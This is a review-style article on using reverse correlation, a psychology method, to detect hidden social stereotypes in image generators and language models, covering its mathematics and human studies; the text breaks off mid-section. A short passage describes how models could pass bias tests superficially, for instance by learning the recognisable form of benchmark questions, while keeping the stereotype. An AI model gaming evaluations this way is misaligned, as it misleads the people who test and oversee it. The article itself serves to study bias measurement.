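# Reverse correlation as a test for hidden social stereotypes in image and text generators

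## What reverse correlation is, and what ordinary bias tests of generators measure

Reverse correlation is a method from experimental psychology for estimating what an observer associates with a category. The experimenter shows the observer many randomly varied stimuli, records which ones the observer picks as fitting the category, and averages the picks. Social psychologists use it to visualize the faces people imagine for groups such as managers or welfare recipients. In principle, the observer can also be an AI model, and the procedure might then uncover stereotyped associations that do not appear in the model's ordinary outputs.

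In a typical trial, a participant sees two pictures side by side. Both show the same blurred face, each under a different layer of random visual noise, and the participant must pick the one that looks more like a manager. Psychologists call this a two-image forced choice because the participant cannot answer "neither". In *Warmth and competence in your face! Visual encoding of stereotype content* (Imhoff, Woelki and colleagues, 2013), 46 people made 770 such choices each, while another 46 picked the face that looked more like a male nursery teacher. The face under the noise, called the base image, was always the same blend of 16 photographs of men.

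One choice carries almost no information, but over hundreds of choices the accidental features of the noise cancel out, and the average of the chosen patterns keeps what they share. Adding that average to the base image gives a classification image, a rough picture of what the participant was looking for. Imhoff and colleagues then showed the classification images to 92 other people, who rated the manager as more competent and less warm than the nursery teacher, although the choosing task had mentioned neither quality. Researchers call it a two-phase procedure when one group makes the images and another rates them.

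### Origins of the method

The method began in hearing research. *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation* (Ahumada, 2001) recounts how in 1965 a graduate student, evidently Ahumada himself, taped the sounds of a standard experiment in which listeners report whether they hear a faint tone in noise. He wanted to find out which features of the noise went with a "yes" and which with a "no". The tones were too weak to find on the tapes, so he had to use a narrower band of noise and play the same recordings repeatedly. In 1971 Ahumada and Lovell replaced the tapes with computer-generated sound, so that they knew the strength of every frequency on every trial and could relate it to the listeners' ratings. Ahumada brought the technique to vision in 1996, with a task in which the observer judged whether two lines were level. *Faces in the mist* (Rieth, Lee and colleagues,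 2011) points out that physiologists had meanwhile used much the same arithmetic to find out which patterns of light make a nerve cell fire.

Reverse correlation gets its name from a change in who defines the signal. In an ordinary detection experiment, the experimenter chooses the signal and counts the participant's hits and errors. *Visualising mental representations* (2017), a primer on the method for social psychologists, emphasises one kind of error, the false alarm. When people report a signal in pure noise, the noise probably resembled what they expected. If the experimenter removes the signal, every "yes" is a false alarm, and the participant alone determines what counts as a signal.

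In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003), Gosselin and Schyns showed observers small squares of white noise, like the picture on an untuned television, and asked whether each contained the letter S. None did, but the observers firmly believed that they had seen one, and the average of the squares they accepted showed an S. Each observer completed 20,000 trials. Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023), in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, give the need for so many trials as a main reason why the method spread slowly. Rieth and colleagues later divided the work among several hundred students, each of whom saw the same 480 noise images. The students reported a face or a letter on about a third of the trials, which is weak evidence of perception because the instructions had told them to say yes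 about half the time. The averages are better evidence, because when the images included an oval outline, the average showed a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth.

Social psychologists adopted a version that needs fewer trials. In *Making the ineffable explicit*, Mangini and Biederman (2004) laid the noise over a base image, a face midway between two categories, and had observers sort the results as male or female, happy or unhappy, or Tom Cruise or John Travolta. The observers did not know that the underlying face was the same throughout each task. Using a base image cuts the number of trials from thousands to several hundred, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, and the usual range is now 300 to 1,000.

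Dotsch and colleagues introduced the two-image forced choice in 2008. They wanted to see how Dutch participants pictured Moroccan and Chinese faces but started from a Scandinavian base image, so a participant who judged one noisy picture at a time might have rejected them all. When participants must choose between two pictures, every trial contributes data. However, an observer with no idea of the category also produces a full set of choices, and therefore an average picture.

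According to the primer, there is no consensus on how to interpret a classification image, which is a product of the observer's mental image, the stimuli and the observer's performance in the task.

### How the AI systems work

An image generator, trained on a very large collection of captioned images, turns a written prompt into a picture. It starts each picture from random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different picture when those numbers change. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it over some tens of steps, using the prompt to guide each step. Some older face generators turn a list of numbers into a face in a single pass. The space of all such lists is the generator's latent space, and neighbouring points in it usually give similar pictures.

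A language model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next word or word fragment based on the words so far, selecting one, adding it and repeating. Developers first train the model on existing text, then on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. In the second stage, it learns to decline some requests and to avoid openly stereotyped replies.

A vision-language model relates images to text. Some models convert each picture and each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score how well the two match. Others answer questions about a picture, and some of these also generate pictures.

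Reverse correlation needs an observer that can compare two pictures and pick one. Many vision-language models can do this, but a generator that accepts only text cannot take the pictures as input. Researchers can use the generator's latent space to produce the random variations and have another observer choose, but the choices then reveal that observer's associations. To learn about the generator itself, they would have to compute a preference from its internal scores.

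### Output-level bias tests

An output-level bias test asks a model directly, or samples what it produces for a prompt, and counts the stereotyped results. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) prompted four versions of Stable Diffusion for pictures of 20 occupations. They used five neutral wordings, such as "a photo of a [job]", and generated 20 images per wording, for a total of 8,000. A face-analysis program then classified the person in each image as a man or a woman, and classified 76.4% as men. Women hold 48% of science jobs according to US labour statistics, but appeared in only 1% to 18% of the images of scientists, depending on the version. One of the two researchers checked 50 labels by hand and agreed with 48. The check was small, but the program would have had to mislabel many women as men, and few men as women, to explain a gap this large.

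The result depends partly on the tester's choice of benchmark and prompt wording. It is reasonable to compare the images with either an even split or the actual workforce, but the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same images. In the newest version, the share of men for a given occupation had an average standard deviation of 13.3 percentage points across the five wordings, compared with 9.6 in the oldest. Some of this variation is due to chance, because with 20 images per wording, sampling error alone could produce a standard deviation of nearly 10 points where three-quarters of the images show men.

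Researchers have used this kind of test since at least 2022. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) generated 100 faces per occupation. An automatic classifier labelled 99% of the software developers as white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white.

For text, a well-known example is BBQ, a set of questions about short passages. Some passages supply the answer, while others leave it open, so the correct reply is that one cannot tell. A model shows bias if it picks the stereotyped person when the answer is open, or if it makes more mistakes when the true answer goes against the stereotype. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to images, using 1,831 sets of three prompts for the same scene. One prompt leaves an attribute such as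 race open, one names the stereotyped attribute and one names its opposite. For the open prompts, the generator Qwen-Image depicted the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%. The researchers had kept only scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned towards the stereotype, so these are not general rates.

### How a model could pass

A model that developers have trained to avoid stereotyped answers might pass such a test and still keep the association. The open questions in BBQ have a recognisable form, so a language model can learn to answer "cannot tell" to any question like them. Developers of image generators can have a language model rewrite prompts before the generator receives them. If it adds "a woman" to half the requests for a chief executive, the count improves, but the generator itself has not changed. Such repairs work best on stereotypes that someone has already identified.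 When Dai and colleagues gave their rewriting and steering methods the exact stereotype behind a prompt, a combined score for bias and fidelity to the prompt rose by up to 9.5 points, compared with at most 2.9 when the methods had to look the stereotype up in a database.

Refusals distort the count in another way. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the open prompts, mostly ones about race, religion and profession. It had the lowest average stereotype score of the four generators compared, but that average covers only the images it returned. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) found that refusals by two image-generating vision-language models differed between social groups and varied from one attempt to the next, so a tester cannot treat the missing images as a random loss. A low count can also mean that the attribute is hard to see. For nationality,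 disability, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status, the automatic judges in *IMPLICIT-Bench* could not read the attribute from more than 70% of the images for open prompts.

This makes hidden associations possible but does not show that they are common. GPT Image 2, a recent commercial system, did not pass, with the highest stereotype score of the four (3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5). Some evidence also points against hidden associations. In scenes where every open-prompt image from Qwen-Image showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype and 54% of requests for its opposite. In scenes where none did, it followed about 38% of each. If default images without the stereotype often hid a pull towards it, the model should still have followed more requests for the stereotype than for its opposite in those scenes. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same pattern. Both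 generators are openly available, though, and the result may not apply to commercial products that filter or rewrite requests.

### Indirect tests and internal measures

People can give the approved answer too, and psychologists developed indirect tests partly for that reason. In an indirect test, researchers infer an association from choices, without asking openly about the stereotype. Imhoff and colleagues used a short form of the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words with two keys as fast as they can. In some blocks, words for competence shared a key with typical activities of managers, such as "delegate". In others, they shared a key with activities of nursery teachers. Participants who had made manager images averaged 859 milliseconds with the first pairing and 1,120 with the second, which suggests that they linked competence more closely with managers than with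 nursery teachers.

The primer argues that a sorting task of this kind shows participants the trait, which may prompt an association that would not otherwise arise. A reverse correlation task is also an indirect test, but it names only the group, so the researcher does not have to guess the stereotype beforehand.

Researchers compute an internal measure from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes an input, or from its embeddings, rather than from its behaviour. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses cosine similarity, which is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. If the embedding of "cooking" is closer to that of a woman's face than to that of a man's, the embeddings associate cooking with women. Such a measure requires access to the embeddings, and it doesn't show whether the association affects what the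 model does.

### Three meanings of "implicit representation"

Claims that a model has an "implicit representation" of a social group can refer to three different things.

Some bias tests measure how a model tends to choose between people. In the benchmark *VIGNETTE* (2025), researchers show a vision-language model portraits of two people without any context and ask which of them is, for instance, dishonest. A model that regularly picks members of one group has such a tendency, whatever causes it. Reverse correlation measures the same kind of tendency, but uses random noise instead of the two identities and a category instead of the trait.

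Ordinary bias tests can also measure the distribution of a generator's outputs. Every version of Stable Diffusion that Gupta and Brown tested returned a man for "programmer" at least 97 times in 100. That proportion describes the model, even if a user sees only one picture. Testers estimate such proportions by sampling, and with some language models they can read the probabilities directly.

The phrase can also mean a pattern of internal activity, which is what internal measures try to capture.

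These need not agree. A generator could return equal numbers of men and women for "manager" because of a rewritten prompt, while a vision-language model built on the same components kept choosing the more masculine of two noisy faces. An embedding could link managers with men without affecting any choice. In the human study by Imhoff and colleagues, participants' scores on the sorting task had almost no relation to how competent their own classification images looked, with correlations of −0.13 and 0.06 in the two conditions. They also noted that earlier work had not tested whether such images are implicit at all. A classification image is therefore direct evidence only of a tendency to choose certain images, and any claim about outputs or internal activity needs separate support.

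Reverse correlation reveals a hidden stereotype in an AI model if the model's choices among randomly varied pictures contain a stable association with a social category, the association comes from the model rather than from chance or the base image, and output-level tests of the same model missed it. The finding would matter more if the association predicted something the model does in ordinary use.

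## The mathematics: what random choices can reveal

Even random choices produce a picture when averaged, so the mathematics must establish when that picture reflects something in the observer, how many choices this takes, and what kind of association the picture represents.

### From choices to a template

The simplest model is the linear observer. The experimenter describes each noise pattern by a list of K random numbers, n, such as the brightness of each pixel. The observer has a weight for each number, and the list of weights, w, is called its template. A positive weight means that raising that number makes the picture look more like the category. The observer multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get the score w·n.

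In the usual face experiment, which Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, describe, one picture carries the pattern n and the other its negative, −n, so that patches lighter in one are darker in the other. The base image adds the same amount to both scores, so a perfectly consistent observer picks the first picture whenever w·n is above zero. Real observers are not perfectly consistent, and the model therefore includes a random number e, the internal noise:

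choice = sign(w·n + e)

The choice is +1 for the first picture and −1 for the second, so the chosen pattern is the choice multiplied by n. Over T trials, the average chosen pattern is

c = (1/T) × the sum of (choice × n)

and adding c to the base image gives the classification image.

Ahumada proved that this kind of average is proportional to w when the noise is Gaussian, meaning that each number independently follows a bell curve. The proof rotates the coordinate system so that its first axis points along w. Only the first coordinate of the noise then affects the choice. The observer's choices keep the patterns in which this coordinate is positive and reverse those in which it is negative, so its average is above zero. The other coordinates still average zero, so the result is w multiplied by a constant. If w has length 1, each noise number has variance 1, and there is no internal noise,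 the constant is √(2/π), or about 0.80.

Internal noise with variance γ² reduces the constant to 0.80/√(1+γ²) but leaves the direction unchanged. Careless answers have a similar effect. If the observer reports its true preference with probability p and the opposite otherwise, the constant is multiplied by 2p − 1, which is zero when the observer is guessing (p = 0.5). *High-Dimensional Estimation of Structured Signals from Non-Linear Observations* (2016) shows this for one-bit answers in general.

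### Observers that are not linear

Neither people nor neural networks simply add up weighted pixels. For a nonlinear observer, let f(n) be the average choice for the pattern n, somewhere between −1 and +1. A result known as Stein's lemma applies to Gaussian noise with variance 1:

average of f(n) × n = average of ∇f(n)

The gradient ∇f(n) lists how much f changes when each noise number rises slightly. For a single noise number z, the lemma follows from integration by parts, because the slope of the bell curve at z is −z times its height. The average chosen noise therefore estimates the average gradient of the response, which is the effect of each noise number averaged over all the patterns the observer might have seen.

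Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014), in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints*, consider any observer, including a nonlinear one, whose answers depend on the noise only through w·n. The average still points along w, even if the experimenter doesn't know the form of that dependence, unless the constant multiplying w is zero.

The constant can be zero when a category has two opposite subtypes. Suppose an observer recognises two kinds of scientist, one much older than the base face and one much younger, and accepts a face more readily the further its age is from the base. Making the face older then raises the score for half of the noise patterns and lowers it for the other half. The average gradient for age is therefore zero, and the classification image shows nothing about age.

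Mirrored pairs make this worse. If n makes the face older, −n makes it younger by the same amount, so the two pictures tie and the observer has to guess. If the observer slightly prefers the older type, the average shows an older face with no sign of the younger one. With single pictures and yes-or-no answers, the experimenter could still detect both subtypes, because age would vary more among the accepted patterns than among all the patterns shown. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) describes a technique for doing this by comparing variances and covariances instead of averages. The technique cannot help with mirrored pairs, because n and −n contribute the same amount to every variance and covariance.

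*Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows that the averaging method can fail for a nonlinear observer when the stimuli are non-Gaussian, but remains correct if the probability of a response is a linear function of the stimulus. The observer's internal noise helps by smoothing a sharp threshold into something closer to a straight line. If the stimulus numbers are correlated, as neighbouring pixels often are, a plain average mixes their effects. The standard correction, given by Borji and Lin, is to replace the average with a least-squares regression of the responses on the stimuli.

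### The trial budget

With a finite number of trials, the coordinates that play no part in the choice do not average exactly zero. Each keeps a random remainder of about 1/√T, and the K − 1 remainders together have a length of about √(K/T). The part of c that points along w has a length of √(2/π). The expected correlation between c and the true template is the second length divided by the length of the whole:

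r ≈ √(2/π) / √(2/π + K/T) = √(a/(1+a)), where a = 2T/(πK)

Two published results confirm the formula, which assumes K independent noise numbers of equal variance. Plan and colleagues give an exact expression for the squared error of such an average. For choices of +1 and −1, it is (K − 2/π)/T, which is almost exactly K/T. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, get the same answer from a different problem, in which an artificial "student" neuron learns a rule from the yes-or-no answers of a "teacher" by adding up the examples. They find that the angle between student and teacher is arctan √(πK/2T), and the cosine of that angle is r. Dividing the angle by 180° gives the probability that the two disagree about a new example, which in reverse correlation is the probability that the estimated template mispredicts the observer's next choice.

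The noise that social psychologists usually lay over faces has 4,092 adjustable numbers. With K = 4,092, the formula gives these values:

| Trials | Correlation, no internal noise | New choices predicted correctly, no internal noise | Correlation, internal noise equal to external |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.21 | 57% | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 62% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.78 | 78% | 0.66 |
| 100,000 | 0.97 | 92% | 0.94 |

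The last column is more realistic for people. According to *Quantitative assessment of intrinsic noise for visually guided behaviour in zebrafish*, internal noise in humans performing sensory tasks near threshold is roughly as large as the fluctuation that external noise causes in their responses, so γ ≈ 1. Because internal noise divides a by 1 + γ², such a person needs about twice as many trials as a noiseless observer to reach the same correlation.

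Researchers can measure γ by showing the same stimulus twice and counting changed answers. Neri discusses this method in *How inherently noisy is human sensory processing?* Under the linear model, an observer with γ = 1 repeats its choice in two-thirds of mirrored pairs. Estimates of γ vary widely. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* treats internal noise between one-fifth and five times the external noise as plausible. Internal noise adds 4% to the number of trials needed at the lower end of that range and multiplies it by 26 at the upper end.

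At the usual 300 to 1,000 trials, one person's classification image is mostly noise. Group averages are much less noisy. The 46 participants whom Imhoff and colleagues asked about managers made 35,420 choices. If they all had the same template, their noise had the usual 4,092 numbers and γ was 1, the group image would correlate with the template at about 0.86, compared with 0.24 for a single participant's image. The noise in individual images may partly explain why scores on the sorting task had almost no relation to how competent the participants' own images looked. If the participants had different templates, the group image would estimate the average template, which might belong to none of them.

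An image can be recognisable even when its correlation is low. In *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies*, raters judged whether bodies in classification images were female. After only 100 trials, the odds of the expected answer were about 3.5 times as high for images meant to be female as for the others. The ratio rose to 7.0 after 300 trials and 8.5 after 700. The correlation depends on every noise number, including those for fine texture, whereas a rater can rely on a few large features such as shoulder width. A recognisable image may therefore be wrong in most of its detail.

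Knowing something about the template in advance can reduce the number of trials needed. If a researcher knew that the observer used only the 250 coarsest noise numbers, the noiseless correlation at 1,000 trials would rise from 0.37 to 0.85. Plan and colleagues prove a more general result for templates with only a few nonzero weights, even when the researcher does not know which ones. For s such weights out of K, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to s log(2K/s) rather than K. With 50 weights out of 4,092, this expression is about 255, although the theorem does not specify the constant that multiplies it. These savings depend on the assumption about the template, and a researcher who assumes a coarse template will get a coarse image whether or not the observer's template is coarse.

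### Distinctive features and typical features

A classification image shows how a category differs from the base image, not necessarily what is typical of the category. Suppose the observer has an ideal manager's face m in mind and picks whichever of b + n and b − n is closer to it, where b is the base image. Their squared distances from m differ by 4n·(b − m), so the observer picks b + n whenever n·(m − b) is positive. This observer is exactly linear, and its template is m − b, so any feature that the ideal manager shares with the base image doesn't appear in the classification image.

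The base image that Imhoff and colleagues used already showed a man, so a participant who pictured managers as men would have had little reason to make the face more masculine. The lack of a masculine shift would therefore not rule out an association between managers and men.

Other observers compare two categories rather than matching a picture to an ideal. Ahumada shows that the best template for telling two signals apart in Gaussian noise is the difference between them, so here too, shared features get no weight. If the question names only one category, the observer has to supply the other, perhaps people in general.

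Counting a generator's outputs instead measures how typical a feature is of a group. Suppose a generator gives glasses to 20% of librarians and 5% of other people, and makes 90% of each group white. Counting the pictures would show that its librarians are usually white and usually do not wear glasses. If an observer with the same associations had to choose which of two people is more likely to be the librarian, it should favour the one with glasses, because glasses are four times as common among librarians. It should ignore skin colour, which does not distinguish the groups. The count and the choices give different results for both features, but both are correct because they measure different things.

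A feature's strong weight in the choices and low count in the outputs are therefore not enough to show a hidden stereotype. The fair comparison is between the generator's pictures of librarians and its pictures of people in general. In this example, that comparison reveals the association with glasses without any reverse correlation. An association is hidden from output tests only if such a comparison does not reveal it.

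### Three set-ups for AI models

The closest equivalent of the human experiment is to show a vision-language model two noisy faces and ask which looks more like a manager. The mathematics is the same, with the model's choices in place of a participant's. The result describes how the model judges pictures. If the model also generates pictures, the faces it generates may not resemble the ones it chooses.

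In text experiments, a model's judgements can differ greatly from what it generates. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports pilot work in which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages and later judged whether messages came from a human or an AI. However the question was worded, GPT-5.4 attributed at most 7% of its own messages to an AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Recognising authorship is a different task from judging social categories, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's judgements match its output.

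A language model that cannot take images as input can instead choose between written descriptions of people. The researcher composes each description at random from a list of attributes and uses regression to estimate how much each attribute affects the choice. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) use a similar analysis on real cases. They had ten language models decide 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, coded each case by 45 yes-or-no features, and estimated how heavily each model weighted each feature. In real cases, some features usually occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Composing descriptions at random avoids this problem, but some of the people described are improbable. This method tests the language model's own association, but only as it affects choices. Researchers need a separate test for what the model writes when someone asks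 for a story about a manager.

In the third set-up, the researcher gives an image generator one prompt, such as "a photo of a manager", makes many pictures from different random inputs, and uses a program to measure a feature in each, such as apparent age. The researcher then multiplies each input by the measured age and averages the results to estimate the change to the input that makes the person look older. Stein's lemma applies directly if the inputs are Gaussian, as they are in diffusion models. No observer chooses between pictures, so the result reflects the generator's own behaviour, apart from any errors in the program's measurements.

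This set-up misses the strongest stereotypes. If every picture of a manager shows a man, gender does not vary, so no input can correlate with it. An ordinary count would find the stereotype. Relating inputs to features is more useful when the outputs are mixed, and when the researcher runs two prompts from the same random numbers to see, for example, which inputs give a woman for "a person" and a man for "a manager".

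If someone else picks the pictures that look like managers, the average of those pictures estimates that person's template. Vondrick, Pirsiavash and colleagues (2014) tested this approach on people in *Learning visual biases from human imagination*. They drew random points in a feature space, where each point is a list of numbers that a computer-vision system uses to describe an image, and turned the points into pictures. Online workers reported which pictures contained a given object, and the researchers estimated the workers' template by subtracting the average rejected point from the average accepted one. When the object was a sports ball, the template was red, like a cricket ball, for workers in India and brown or orange for American workers. Both groups saw noise from the same distribution, so the difference must have come from the people.

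A diffusion model could itself be the observer, because it is trained to predict the noise added to a picture, given the caption. The accuracy of that prediction can serve as a score. The researcher could present both pictures of a mirrored pair with the caption "a manager" and count the one whose noise the model predicts more accurately as its choice. Subtracting each picture's score for the caption "a person" would remove a general bias toward pictures that are easier to predict. This would test the generator's own concept, but through a score that users don't see.

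### A worked example with text

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a language model associates with the word "manager". The researcher lists 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as being a woman, being over 50, having a regional accent and playing the piano, then describes made-up people by tossing a coin for each attribute. The researcher gives the model two of these descriptions, asks which person is more likely to be a manager, and repeats this for 2,000 pairs.

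For each attribute, the researcher records +1 if only the first person has it, −1 if only the second has it, and 0 if both or neither do. Logistic regression then fits the equation

log-odds of choosing the first person = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + b₂₀d₂₀

where the d's are the recorded differences and each b is the weight of one attribute. The constant b₀ measures any general preference for the first option.

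The trial-budget formula gives an approximate answer here too, because a sum over many attributes is close to Gaussian. With K = 20 and T = 2,000, a is about 64, and the expected correlation between estimated and true weights is 0.99. Internal noise equal to the external noise would lower the correlation only to 0.98. Without internal noise, even 200 pairs would give 0.93. If all 20 weights were the same size, each estimate would lie about eight standard errors from zero, so the experiment could also detect attributes with considerably smaller effects.

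This precision applies only to attributes on the list. If the model associates managers with being tall and no description mentions height, no number of pairs will show it. Omitting height does not distort the other weights, because the attributes vary independently. But needing a list removes part of the appeal of reverse correlation, since the researcher must still think of the attributes to test, even without having to guess which ones go with managers. Noise on a face needs no such list, although it can only produce features that its patterns can form.

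A model's output might also depend on combinations of attributes. Having young children might count against a woman but in favour of a man. The weight for children could then be near zero, just as opposite subtypes cancel in an image. The researcher can add a term for each pair of attributes, but 20 attributes form 190 pairs. With 210 weights to estimate, the expected correlation at 2,000 trials falls to about 0.93.

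Simple weights may nevertheless predict a model's decisions well. Weller and Barkett had five language models assess 1,000 loan applications described by 20 characteristics. On a balanced subset of 600, a regression on those characteristics ranked an application the model had approved above one it had rejected with a probability of 0.91 to 0.94, depending on the model. Credit decisions may follow simple weights more closely than judgements about who looks or sounds like a manager, so these figures do not carry over directly.

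### What changes when the observer is a model

The most obvious difference is that models can complete far more trials than people. Vondrick and colleagues paid online workers 10 cents per 100 images, or $150 for 150,000 answers. People also get tired. Borji and Lin ran a million small noise images through a standard image classifier in about two minutes on one graphics processor. Large vision-language models are much slower, but 100,000 pairs is still realistic, and with that many the face noise yields a correlation of about 0.95.

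With so many trials, even a very weak preference produces a clear template. If a language model follows its template in 51% of pairs and does the opposite in the rest, a million pairs would recover the weights in the 20-attribute example with a correlation of 0.96, although the weights barely affect any single choice. The correlation measures how accurately researchers have recovered the shape of the association, not its strength, so they also need to report how far the template shifts the choices.

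With some language models, researchers can read the probabilities assigned to "first" and "second". They then don't need to sample an answer, which removes the internal noise that sampling adds. How much this helps depends on the analysis. If the log-odds are exactly linear in the noise patterns, averaging the patterns weighted by the log-odds raises the correlation at 1,000 trials only from 0.37 to 0.44, because most of the error comes from chance variation in the patterns. Regression removes that error too, and recovers all 4,092 weights exactly from 4,093 pairs, with the extra pair needed to estimate the constant. Real models are not exactly linear and would need more pairs.

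With full access to a model, a researcher can compute the gradient for each noisy picture directly. By Stein's lemma, the average of these gradients estimates the same quantity as reverse correlation, and this method needs far fewer pictures. Reverse correlation is therefore most useful for commercial systems that return only an answer.

Models also tend to favour the first option regardless of content. Because the order of the patterns is random, this does not create a false template, but it wastes trials. If a constant preference leads a model to choose the first picture 80% of the time, averaging the chosen noise is only about as precise as it would be with half as many trials and no preference. Regression with a constant term loses the equivalent of only about a quarter of the trials. Showing every pair in both orders also lets the researcher identify answers that depend only on position.

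Yes-or-no questions have a similar weakness when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. In the loan experiment, DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good, although both received the same balanced set of cases. By Ahumada's formulas, a linear observer that answers yes 5.5% of the time needs about 2.7 times as many trials as one that answers yes half the time.

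Refusals are harder to correct for because they may depend on the content. If a model refuses to choose whenever two people differ in religion, the remaining pairs contain no information about religion, which may be the attribute the researcher wanted to test. The other weights then describe only the pairs that the model judged. The researcher can still run a second regression, with refusal as the outcome, to find which attributes trigger it.

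Finally, repeated runs of one model are not independent participants, because they all share one set of weights. Human participants each have their own template, and the variation between them lets a researcher generalise to people who did not take part. If the settings remove all randomness, running a model on the same pairs again gives the same answers and adds no information. New pairs improve the estimate of that model's template under the wording used, but they provide no evidence about other models or wordings. To generalise across those, the researcher has to vary both and treat each model or wording as one case, however many choices it contributes.

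## Experiments on people: the faces they have in mind for social groups

Experiments on people can show whether reverse correlation picks up real stereotypes, because researchers can compare the images with other evidence about the same people or groups. It matters whether the researchers predicted a stereotype or discovered it in the images, because confirming a familiar stereotype does not show that the method can find unknown ones. It also matters whether the images relate to attitudes or behaviour that the researchers measured separately. Nearly all the studies below use the two-phase procedure, with raters who do not know which group the image makers had in mind.

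### Moroccans and welfare recipients

In *Ethnic Out-Group Faces Are Biased in the Prejudiced Mind* (2008), Dotsch and colleagues predicted that prejudiced people would picture more negatively stereotyped faces for an ethnic out-group. They studied how Dutch participants pictured Moroccans, a highly stigmatised minority in the Netherlands, and measured prejudice with an Implicit Association Test that used Moroccan names. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Prejudice Affects Perception of Ethnic Minority Faces*, raters found the faces made by prejudiced participants more criminal-looking. The first experiment showed this for subgroups of participants. The second used more trials to make each person's image clearer, and found the same link for individuals.

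This is the kind of evidence a test for hidden stereotypes needs, because a separate measure of each person's prejudice predicted that person's image. However, a later replication found a weaker link. In *Reverse-Correlating Mental Representations of Romani Faces*, Rosická (2018) repeated the second experiment with 34 Czech participants, about as many as in the original. Each made 500 choices, compared with 770 in the original, and 91 raters judged every image. More prejudiced participants made faces that looked significantly less intelligent, but only marginally more criminal. Rosická concluded that the small effects cast doubt on the robustness of the original finding. With 34 image makers, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about ±0.34, so a study of this size cannot distinguish a modest link from none.

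In *The Relationship Between Mental Representations of Welfare Recipients and Attitudes Toward Welfare*, Brown-Iannuzzi, Dotsch and colleagues (2017) wanted to know why Americans often oppose redistribution despite rising inequality, and suspected that racial stereotypes shape ideas of who benefits (Association for Psychological Science, *Image of ‘Typical’ Welfare Recipient Linked With Racial Stereotypes*). Their base image blended the faces of a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman (Medical Xpress, 2016). Raters judged the average image of a welfare recipient to be more African American than that of a non-recipient, and closer to stereotypes of both welfare recipients and African Americans.

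Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues then showed the two average images to new participants and asked whether they supported giving each person welfare benefits. Participants were less supportive of the person in the welfare-recipient image, so the features in that image were enough to change a decision about an individual. But these participants had not made the images, so the experiment does not show that people who picture a Black recipient are more opposed to welfare.

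Ratner, Dotsch and colleagues divided people into two arbitrary groups and had image makers picture members of their own group or the other one. In an economic game, other participants placed more trust in the faces that represented the image makers' own group. Here too, the image influenced its viewers' behaviour, which is different from predicting the behaviour of its maker.

### Immigrants and citizens

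Hutchings, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens*, tested both the stereotype and its link to the image makers' own attitudes. In the study, 217 students in California made 400 choices each. About half picked the face that looked more like an immigrant, and the rest picked the one that looked more like a natural-born US citizen. The base image was a White man. Raters judged each student's image separately, so the results do not depend on averaging the images within a condition. Such averaging can inflate false positives.

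The researchers predicted that the immigrant images would look less competent, less trustworthy and less White than the citizen images, and ratings from 290 people confirmed all three predictions. On seven-point scales, the immigrant images scored 4.16 for competence and 3.52 for trustworthiness, while the citizen images scored 4.49 and 3.81. Raters classified the immigrant images as White 57% of the time and the citizen images 68%.

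In a second test, 225 students saw an image for 150 milliseconds and then judged an unrelated drawing of a face. They called the drawing more competent than average on 59% of trials after an immigrant image and 60% after a citizen image. For trustworthiness, the figures were 50% and 52%. These differences were statistically significant but very small.

The students who made the images rated their warmth towards immigrants at about 79 on average, on a scale from 0 to 99. Hutchings and colleagues tested whether a student's reported warmth, score on an Implicit Association Test, or being born abroad predicted how raters saw that student's image of an immigrant. Two of the 27 relationships they tested were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Students with warmer feelings made images that prompted slightly more trust in the brief-exposure test, but not in the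 direct ratings. Students born outside the United States made images that raters classified as Asian slightly more often.

The images may reflect a stereotype the students knew from their culture but did not endorse. Or the individual images may have been too noisy to reveal a link with their makers' attitudes. By the trial-budget formula, an image from 400 choices would correlate with its maker's template at only about 0.24, even without internal noise. Hutchings and colleagues also warn that they may have had too few image makers to detect a small effect. The failure to find a link is therefore weak evidence that attitudes have no influence.

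Earlier studies also disagree about whether image makers' attitudes are linked to their images. In their review, Hutchings and colleagues cite two that found a link, including the Moroccan study, and three that did not. One of the three found that people's dehumanisation of Arabs did not predict how dehumanised their images of Arabs looked. Images can still differ between groups of image makers. For example, raters judged Black participants' images of police officers more negatively than White participants' images.

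### Friendships and invented groups

Experiments provide better evidence about causes when researchers vary what the image makers have in mind. In *Knowledge About Individuals’ Interracial Friendships Is Systematically Associated With Mental Representations*, Kunst, Onyeador and Dovidio (2021) randomly assigned Black and White Americans to look for a person with mostly Black friends, mostly White friends or an equal number of each. Each participant made 300 choices between noisy versions of a man's face, which was Black in one experiment (181 people) and White in another (183 people).

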